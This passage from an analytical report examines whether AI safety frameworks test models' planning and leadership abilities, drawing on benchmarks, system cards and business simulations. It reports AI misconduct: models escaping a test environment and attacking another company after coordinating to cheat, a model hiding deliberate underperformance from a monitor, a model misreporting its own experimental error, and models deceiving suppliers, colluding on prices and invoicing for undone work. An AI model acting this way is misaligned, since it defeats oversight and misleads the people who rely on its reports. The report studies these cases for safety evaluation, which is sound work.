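A high score on the index also does not guarantee good results on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two in the title, which have the highest scores on the index. The tasks did not test leadership, so it remains unknown how closely leadership ability corresponds to scores on the index.

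Even a strong correlation between the index and leadership would not be enough for an inability argument. If the correlation were 0.8, the standard deviation of leadership ability among models with the same index score would still be 60% of that among all models, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The developer has to show that one particular model falls below a limit, and that model could be an unusually good leader for its score. Nobody has established what index score would correspond to being able to lead a dangerous group.

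If leadership does track general capability, the gap in technical inability arguments is wider. Suppose a developer removes dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model then fails biology tests but remains strong at everything else. Those failures would look reassuring, but they would be poor evidence that the model couldn't lead biologists, because its general ability, and with it any ability to lead, would be almost unchanged.

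### Trust, law, physical presence and detection

Even a model with excellent leadership skills would face obstacles that have little to do with skill. It cannot meet people in person or inspect a workshop. Group members may refuse to take risks for a leader they have never seen, and the law deters many people from joining.

Secrecy also gets harder as a group grows. If each member has an independent 5% chance of exposing the group, the chance that it stays secret is 66% with eight members and 36% with twenty. A capable leader needs enough people to cover all the skills, but each one adds to the risk of exposure. Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that secrecy hampered covert weapons programs suggests that the problem is real.

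These obstacles mostly affect a model that has to build a group from nothing. They matter much less if the model only advises a human leader whom the group already trusts. The leader can hold the meetings and inspect the workshop while the model works out who should do what, and the quality of the model's advice could then determine whether the group succeeds.

A misaligned model inside an AI company might also start with some trust. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* notes that such a model would talk to employees in many roles, and that its attempts to steer their decisions could look like ordinary help. Employees would not have to join a criminal group, and many would never know they were helping a misaligned model. The law would deter them less because they would believe they were doing their jobs.

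These obstacles may well reduce the risk, but they cannot support an inability argument, which Clymer and colleagues require to hold without any safeguards. Police work, suspicious colleagues and company monitoring are all safeguards of some kind, and they can weaken even if the model doesn't change. For example, people who get used to taking instructions from AI systems at work may become more willing to follow them elsewhere. A developer who relies on these obstacles has to provide evidence about them, which a test of the model's technical skill does not supply.

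### Can a leader without expertise judge experts?

Defenders of technical tests can reasonably reply that a leader who does not understand a field may be unable to tell a competent expert from a confident fraud, or a sound result from a worthless one. If so, a model's technical failures would also limit its ability to lead. A model that knows no chemistry, for example, would choose the wrong chemists and believe them when they were mistaken.

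There is some evidence that current models judge other people's work poorly. Faisal reports that in METR's newest tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below that standard.

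The reply is weaker when a leader can easily check the work. Anyone can see whether the festival's lights turn on, so the coordinator does not need to understand wiring. A leader can also ask two experts to check each other, although a small or secret group may have only one. The reply is strongest when a mistake stays hidden until the end, or when only a specialist can recognize it. Those conditions are common in difficult scientific work, which is one reason to think that a model without technical knowledge would be less useful to a weapons program than to a street festival.

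Still, most technical tests measure whether a model can do the work, and judging work often takes less skill. Many people who could not write a good novel can tell which of two novels is better. A model might fail to find a flaw in a program but still recognize which of two hackers had found a real one. To use the reply in a safety case, a developer would have to test the model's ability to judge work directly, for example by asking it to choose between experts' answers to harmless problems when some are wrong.

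## Do current safety frameworks test for strategy and coordination?

Planning appears fairly often in AI developers' safety frameworks. Some of the tests require a good deal of it, but they nearly always grade a technical result. Coordinating people barely appears in the frameworks, and the tests OpenAI uses for its main thresholds don't include it.

### Political strategy and long-horizon planning in 2023

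*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains an early list of nine dangerous capabilities. Its 21 authors included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so people at all three companies had these abilities in mind before the companies published their frameworks. Cyber-offense and weapons acquisition are on the list, and so are two abilities that a leader needs:

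- Political strategy is the social modeling and planning that someone needs to gain and use political influence. Success with one person is not enough, because the definition calls for situations with several actors and a rich social context.
- Long-horizon planning is making plans with many steps that unfold over a long time or depend on one another. The model has to adapt when it meets obstacles or opponents, and it has to cope with unfamiliar settings without much trial and error.

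Long-horizon planning is almost the same as campaign planning. Political strategy covers only part of organizational coordination, because someone can influence a group without organizing its work.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as an example of political strategy, that a model might score highly in forecasting competitions about world affairs or political negotiations. They give no similar indicator for long-horizon planning.

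Forecasts are easy to grade because the outcomes eventually become known. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a model gives a street festival a 5% chance of going ahead and it does not, the score is 0.05² = 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. The model gets this score for predicting the failure and would get no credit for knowing how to prevent it.

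A high forecasting score is therefore weak evidence that a model could lead. A low score is slightly stronger evidence that it couldn't, since a leader who keeps misjudging what people will do will make bad plans. But that leader could ask someone else for forecasts.

Shevlane and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, noting that users, paid online workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks. They also expect the riskiest cases to combine several abilities. They therefore propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities together would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A developer with a separate threshold for each field can't easily follow this rule, because a model might stay below every threshold and still have the one ability that a particular group lacks.

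Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left many generally useful abilities off their list, such as browsing the internet and understanding text. Managing people is arguably another such ability, because it is as useful in a hospital as in a criminal group. But planning is just as general, and they included it.

### How OpenAI reclassified persuasion and autonomy

A beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a combined category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each of these three categories has a "High" threshold, for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, for abilities that create a new kind of threat.

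OpenAI removed persuasion and split autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a tracked category. Long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. According to its announcement of the change, OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules against political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

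OpenAI's reasoning fits mass political persuasion better than it fits leadership. Persuading eight people to keep working together is not an influence operation and causes no severe harm by itself. Its danger depends on what the eight people are doing, so a framework that tests whether persuasion alone could kill thousands will miss that danger.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions sufficient to bring about one of the framework's "High" threats, without a human directing the model. These actions can include deceiving people where necessary. This ability clearly involves planning, but the definition leaves out a model that plans for a group of people, because the people carry out the actions and may well be giving the orders.

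The category also has consequences only for models that reach High or Critical in a tracked category, for which OpenAI suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment. A model that planned very well but scored low on biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger any response. This makes sense if planning is dangerous only in a model that also has the technical skill, but a group of human experts could supply that skill instead.

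*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects strongly to the change. OpenAI considered the threat models for long-range autonomy too immature for a tracked category, but the commentary argues that autonomy was emerging too quickly for that to be a good reason. METR's time horizons have grown since then, which supports the objection for tasks that a model does alone.

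For OpenAI to make leadership a tracked category, there would have to be a plausible path from leadership ability to severe harm, and evaluators would have to be able to measure the ability. The harm would have to be immediate or impossible to remedy. It would also have to be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021.

The disappointing history of state weapons programs suggests that AI could plausibly lead to harm by helping a group with capable scientists and poor management. The "net new" criterion is harder to meet, because human managers have always existed, though a particular group may have been unable to find or afford a good one. Measurement is the main obstacle, and the problem is partly circular, because OpenAI will not track an ability it cannot measure, and developers have less reason to build tests for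 an ability they do not track. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and measurements for its research categories, which offers a way to break this circle, but coordinating people is not one of those categories.

OpenAI plans to revise the framework. In July 2026 it disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to combine monitoring, alignment and security in a broader approach. It does not mention persuasion, or planning as an ability to measure. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on its newest models, assessed the same three tracked categories.

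Other frameworks cover more of the abilities a leader needs. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers harmful manipulation and whether a model's instrumental reasoning could let it undermine human control. The company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro addressed the second danger with tests of stealth and situational awareness. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes planning and strategizing among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for severe risks, which is a weaker duty than testing planning against a threshold. Anthropic's remaining inability claim about biology, that its models cannot replace rare experts, concerns expertise rather than planning or coordination.

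### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests the company used for its ratings in each tracked category. These tests require much more planning than the capture-the-flag challenges in Goemans and colleagues' template, but only in some fields.

In biology, four tests address the High threshold, which concerns helping novices create known threats. In these tests, the model finds errors in laboratory procedures and answers questions about practical skills. OpenAI chose them because it believes laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, is a main bottleneck for novices. Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programs supports that belief, but she also blames poor organization, which none of the four tests measures.

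Four more tests address the Critical threshold, which covers helping an expert develop a new threat or completing the whole process without human intervention. All four require scientific predictions, such as how a change to a protein will affect its function.

OpenAI's analysis of possible attackers is broader than these tests, covering lone attackers, non-state groups and state programs. A workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped OpenAI define the bottlenecks at the Critical level: creative ideation, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. Help with planning and organization would most naturally count as operational assistance, and a model's ability to predict protein behavior is poor evidence of how well it could give that help.

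The cyber tests come closer to a leader's work. A model can reach the Critical threshold by devising and carrying out a new strategy against a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra such goals for a web browser and the core of an operating system, along with source code and standard tools. They supervised the attempts but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

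In the browser test, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. Astra had to choose among approaches and abandon those that failed, so these tests are good evidence of planning in at least one technical field.

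Astra could also use up to 64 subagents, AI helpers that each work on part of a task. Dividing work among them is a form of coordination, but OpenAI graded the finished attack. A good result could therefore come from good coordination, Astra's own technical skill, or very capable subagents. The subagents also had no reason to quit or demand more of the credit, as people might.

OpenAI already defines its thresholds for AI self-improvement by what a whole organization achieves. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One sign of the Critical threshold is that the company can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. A model could conceivably help a laboratory towards either threshold by managing its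 research better.

The tests are still about engineering. Astra had to find bugs in 41 past experiments, write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, train small models and enter machine learning competitions. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems (78%). None of these tests measures whether Astra can choose better research projects or keep two teams from duplicating each other's work.

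Some evaluators put models into situations that call for strategy. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) built more than 1,000 such scenarios and tested 11 open-weight models on them. Some scenarios involve long-term planning, and others involve several agents that can cooperate, compete or form a coalition against human oversight. An AI judge or a person checks the model's answer and reasoning against a list of warning signs, such as making false promises. The share of cases with signs of risky behavior ranged from 14% to 73% across the models.

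These scenarios measure what a model is inclined to do, but provide little evidence about whether its strategy would work. A model with a dishonest plan would look risky even if the plan had no chance of succeeding, and a model that managed a harmful group honestly and very well might look safe. Kumarage and colleagues also found that newer generations of models did much better, and suggest that these models may increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

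The table separates the abilities that appear in these documents from those that evaluators tested.

| Document or tests | Technical skill | Persuasion | Planning | Coordination of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues' list | Named | Named | Named | Partly named, as political strategy |
| OpenAI's beta framework | Named | Named | Partly named, as autonomy | No category |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Named, with thresholds | Left to other policies | Partly named, as a research category | No category |
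| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in the tracked categories | Tested | No test | Tested within technical tasks | No test, though Astra could direct AI helpers |
| Kumarage and colleagues' scenarios | No test | Inclination tested | Inclination tested | Inclination tested in scenarios with several agents |

The escape into Hugging Face's systems shows that models can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a timeline of the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks to models in training, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the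 attack. Because the models were cooperating with one another, this is only indirect evidence about their ability to lead people.

### Where inability claims still carry weight

The missing tests matter most where a developer still argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. In cybersecurity, developers can no longer make that argument for the most capable models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and retired its capture-the-flag tests because models had become too good at them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on December 1, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The setup favored the models, since the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a mistake had given the models extra access at the start. But GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into the network,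 and GPT-6.2 Astra did it at a median cost of $168.

Developers of models that pass the cyber tests have to rely on safeguards against hacking whether or not the models can also organize hackers. The gap in testing for strategy and coordination remains for weaker models that still fail the cyber tests.

Claims that models lack the ability for AI self-improvement are also starting to fail. GPT-6 Astra was below OpenAI's High threshold for this ability in September 2026. Less than eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it, although the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

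Biology is the field where developers still rely most on a model's inability to cause harm, at least for the worst outcomes. For example, Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher biology threshold. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as High, partly because it scored 56% on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22%. But OpenAI also found that Astra missed the provisional threshold on all four tests for the Critical level. Astra came closest in predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529.

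These results are reasonable evidence that Astra could not replace an expert designer, but much weaker evidence of what it could add to a group that already has one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. CSIS contrasts this with a study of written work, in which non-experts who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used the internet alone. Better written plans apparently do not guarantee better laboratory work.

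The trial provides the strongest evidence of these results because it measured finished laboratory work instead of answers to questions. It supports the view that practical skill limits what novices can do with a model's advice. But the lack of a statistically significant result does not rule out a smaller effect, and the models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026. Trained scientists also have much of the practical skill that novices lack, so a model that gave them a better division of work might help them in a way that a trial with novices would not reveal.

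CSIS describes the difference with an image of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible, and each attacker starts with part of a ladder, built from money, expertise, equipment and people. A model can add some of the missing rungs, including plans, and how much they matter depends on which rungs the attacker already has. CSIS therefore recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can achieve with and without a model. Comparisons between organizations could detect a contribution to leadership, although the image includes people only as a resource and leaves out how well somebody directs them.

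All these claims of inability also assume that the model did its best on the tests. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately underperformed on. The same monitor had caught nearly all such questions with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide its abilities, but not whether it would choose to.

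OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. Testing fine-tuned models is one way to narrow the gap, and Clymer and colleagues require fine-tuning in their method. According to Fortune, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticized the 2025 framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. The framework still mentions fine-tuning for models whose weights OpenAI will release.

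OpenAI's safeguards may not make up for what the tests miss, because some of them are built around the same technical categories. Its monitoring for misuse in biology and cybersecurity starts with a classifier that passes on only conversations about those fields. Requests to schedule eight people's work or settle a quarrel between two of them would usually involve neither field, so the classifier would not pass them on. Astra has other protections, including training to refuse help with violent attacks, and these could work if the conversation made the group's purpose clear.

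## How well can AI models plan a whole operation?

AI tools can now write some kinds of plan faster than trained people and with fewer mistakes. The evidence that they can keep an operation on course for months is more mixed, though the best models are improving steadily. Almost none of this evidence comes from cases where a model had people to lead.

Writing a plan and revising it are different abilities and need different tests. At the street festival, where each of the eight people has a 90% chance of doing their job, even a perfect plan goes through unchanged only 43% of the time. The rest of the time, the result depends on how the planner responds when something goes wrong, which experts cannot grade by reading the plan in advance.

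### Grading plans on paper

The closest precedent in safety testing is an exercise that the research organization RAND began in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how researchers played malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack. Twelve teams of three worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had different language models. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

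Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the plans again. The researchers combined the ratings for biology and operations into one viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The experts rated none of the plans as satisfactory.

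With only twelve teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. One of the two models refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet. The result therefore partly reflects that model's safeguards, but an inability argument has to hold even without safeguards.

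The combined score can also hide a model's help with organization. In one scenario, a team with a model scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37. The team with only the internet scored 3.00 and 4.25, for a viability of 3.57. The formula makes sense for judging whether an attack would work, because an attack needs both parts, but the score rises little when a model improves only the operational side. Teams with this model scored higher on operations than the internet-only teams in three scenarios and equally in the fourth. That is weak evidence of a benefit, because even if the model made no difference, its teams would win all three untied comparisons one time in eight by chance.

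Mouton and colleagues found that a team's makeup seemed to matter more than access to a model. They added two teams whose members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Even with a model, these teams got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. This fits the view that planning cannot make up for missing expertise, though there were only two such teams and the models were early ones.

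The study tested whether a model helps people write a plan. Participants divided the work among themselves and did not have to carry out the plan. As evidence about AI, the study is now mostly of historical interest, but its design is still useful because it graded the operational parts of a plan separately from the scientific parts.

Anthropic ran a related comparison before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%. The newer model and the missing safeguards could both explain why this result differs from RAND's. The overall score does not separate technical knowledge from organization.

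### Military plans in under a minute

The US Air Force has compared machine planning with human planning more directly, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, in July 2025, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle management problems in an hour. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development.

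Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, a set of 300 options would contain about 90 invalid ones, which a commander would need some way to recognize. The defense news site TWZ, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, also reported that the tools sometimes produced made-up information.

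In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and machine systems produced courses of action, which are detailed plans for dealing with a tactical problem. The plans had to account for risk, fuel, time, routes and which forces to send together. Nellis Air Force Base reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that only 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best machine system took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans met that standard.

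This large difference is good evidence that software can beat trained people at writing a certain kind of plan, but the comparison favored the software in two ways. The Air Force compared people with the best of several tools, not a typical one. The scenario also involved several military services and was of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Planners might do better on problems they have practiced.

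The Air Force was testing tools that companies had built for the purpose, so the results do not show how well a general-purpose model would do without them. A military planner can also assume that the units already exist, have known abilities, and will follow orders. A leader of volunteers or a covert group has to recruit and keep people first, so a plan that is valid for an air force might be useless to that leader. The experiment also judged the plans without carrying them out, so it did not test how an enemy or a broken aircraft would affect them.

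### A simulated year in business

Business simulations test how well a model carries out a plan. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

The simulation includes problems that force a manager to change plans. Suppliers may overcharge or swap the goods, deliveries may arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders.

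In September 2026 the best model was GPT-6 Astra, which finished with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 third with $11,182. The best score has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. Andon Labs found that the top models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. A festival coordinator who has to keep calling eight people would need similar persistence.

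Nobody has published a human score on the same task. Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. An ordinary manager might make much less.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index when it came out in November 2026. Surprisingly, it came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected that it was being tested and even recalled the paper describing the benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

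Fable 5.2's 12th place is evidence against using a general index as a substitute for a planning test. But it is poor evidence that the model cannot run a business, because the model might act differently if it believed the suppliers were real. An evaluator would have to rule out this possibility before using the score in an inability argument.

The same model also came first in ORGWorld, a simulation of nine-hour workdays in which models' duties change and they have to follow an organization's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If success on one day did not affect the next, Fable 5.2 would have about a 16% chance (0.696^5) of completing a five-day week without a failed day.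 The completion rate does not show whether a model notices and repairs a failure, which matters more because a campaign can usually survive a failed day.

The people in these simulations are suppliers, customers or sources of work. The simulations include no members of the model's own team who might lose interest or hide a delay, as the human staff of an AI-run shop might.

### Real customers

On November 30, 2026, three models started five businesses each for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with $1,000 of real money per business. They had to come up with the ideas, build websites and sell to real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules: no human help, no unsolicited messages to potential customers, delivery within 24 hours, and no product that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

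All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours. Averaging Andon Labs' figures for the individual businesses gives these results:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra won by selling nothing and spending very little. It had calculated that doing nothing would bring the highest profit, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), and Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Given how the other businesses did, the calculation was correct for a three-day contest. But doing nothing would be a bad way to start a real company, which usually has to spend money before it earns any. Fable 5.2's businesses took in $698 in sales, so they may have been closer to working even though they lost more.

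The test provides little evidence about how models compare with people, because no human founders worked under the same rules and 77 hours is too short to tell a bad business plan from a good one that needs time. It does show that a profit score can reward a model for avoiding the task. A leadership test that counted only failures would have the same problem.

The startup Bottleneck Labs ran a similar experiment, giving each of seven models $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing in 72 hours. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. When email providers blocked its mass mailings, Qwen 3.8 changed its plan and began invoicing strangers, billing them more than $12,000 for work it had not done, but nobody paid.

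Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier run in which GPT-5.6 Sol took over a working phone app and had 24 hours to make it grow. The model started with sensible improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. One run proves little, but the technical work went well, and the model got stuck where it needed other people to respond.

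### Bargaining with several parties at once

The board game Diplomacy tests planning among people who have plans of their own. Seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises, and a player who cannot win allies usually loses.

In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This was early evidence that an AI system could coordinate its plans with several people through conversation. But Cicero combined a language model with a separate program for choosing moves, and its designers had built it only for Diplomacy.

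By 2025, general-purpose models could also play Diplomacy. When the media company Every had models play one another, OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving its opponents. No humans played in those games, so they do not show whether o3 could have won people over as Cicero did.

Andon Labs has added competition to its vending simulation by placing several models' machines at the same location and letting the models email each other. In a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

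Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a newer group of models did not collude. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games, with an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

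Players can gain by breaking promises in these games because each player has its own score. An ally in Diplomacy is also a rival, and a supplier's losses don't lower the score of the player who cheated it. By contrast, a leader who cheats the group's members may lose the people who do the work. Success in these games is therefore evidence that a model can understand other parties' interests and make deals, but it could also reflect habits that would break up a team. To distinguish the two, evaluators could score the group's result and run the game long enough for members to leave.

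### Predicting what will happen

A planner also has to judge how events are likely to turn out. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. It scores forecasts by squared error, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, so lower scores are better. Before adjustment, someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

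In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extended the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Today's models may therefore have already closed the gap, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to how they compare with superforecasters.

A model that matched the superforecasters could still choose badly between plans. The choice depends on the difference between two forecasts, and that difference can be smaller than the errors in forecasts that earn a good score. Suppose that hiring a second electrician would raise the festival's chance of going ahead from 60% to 65%. A forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points about one of these chances could easily conclude that a second electrician would make the festival less likely to go ahead. Yet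 that error adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected score for that question.

### Who made the strategic decisions?

In the best-known case of an AI model working in a real hostile operation, people were in charge. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation, such as whether to move on to the next stage. Claude also sometimes overstated what it had achieved, so the operators had to check its results.

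The operators provided most of the direction, even though Claude did most of the work. A few decisions about whom to attack and when to continue can determine the result of thousands of smaller actions, so a model's share of the work is a misleading measure of who leads. The operators may have kept those decisions because they already knew what they wanted or because they did not trust the model, so the case does not show that Claude would have made them badly. The case is evidence of how one group divided the work in 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now.

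Strategic judgment can be studied more safely in research, where somebody has to decide which questions to ask and which results matter. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

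A reasonable plan can still fail during the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra detected a problem but attributed it to the models' abilities instead of its own setup, and presented the failures as an important finding. A festival coordinator who made this mistake might replace a good electrician for being late when the schedule had given the wrong time.

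The main result of Hong's November study was that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Of the two leading models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's general index. Fable 5.1 had averaged 65% a few weeks earlier, so Anthropic's models may be improving quickly at this kind of work. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

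On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model working alone might lose one good idea this way, but a model in charge of experts could repeatedly overrule the people who are right. None of the tasks put a model in charge of experts, so it is unknown how often this would happen or whether the experts would push back.

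## How well do AI models work in and manage teams of AI agents?

The best AI models are fairly good teammates for other AI agents, but they overlook problems that nobody has pointed out to them and give in to insistent teammates. There is less evidence about how well models manage such teams, and it is less favorable. In one experiment, a model that managed its team step by step achieved less than one that handed out all the tasks at the start.

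Testing models on teams of AI agents is convenient because researchers can give every model an identical team and repeat a test thousands of times, which would be very expensive with people.

### The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how well a model works as a teammate. It has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight dimensions of teamwork. About two in five come from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and the rest come from existing tests of coding, negotiation and other skills.

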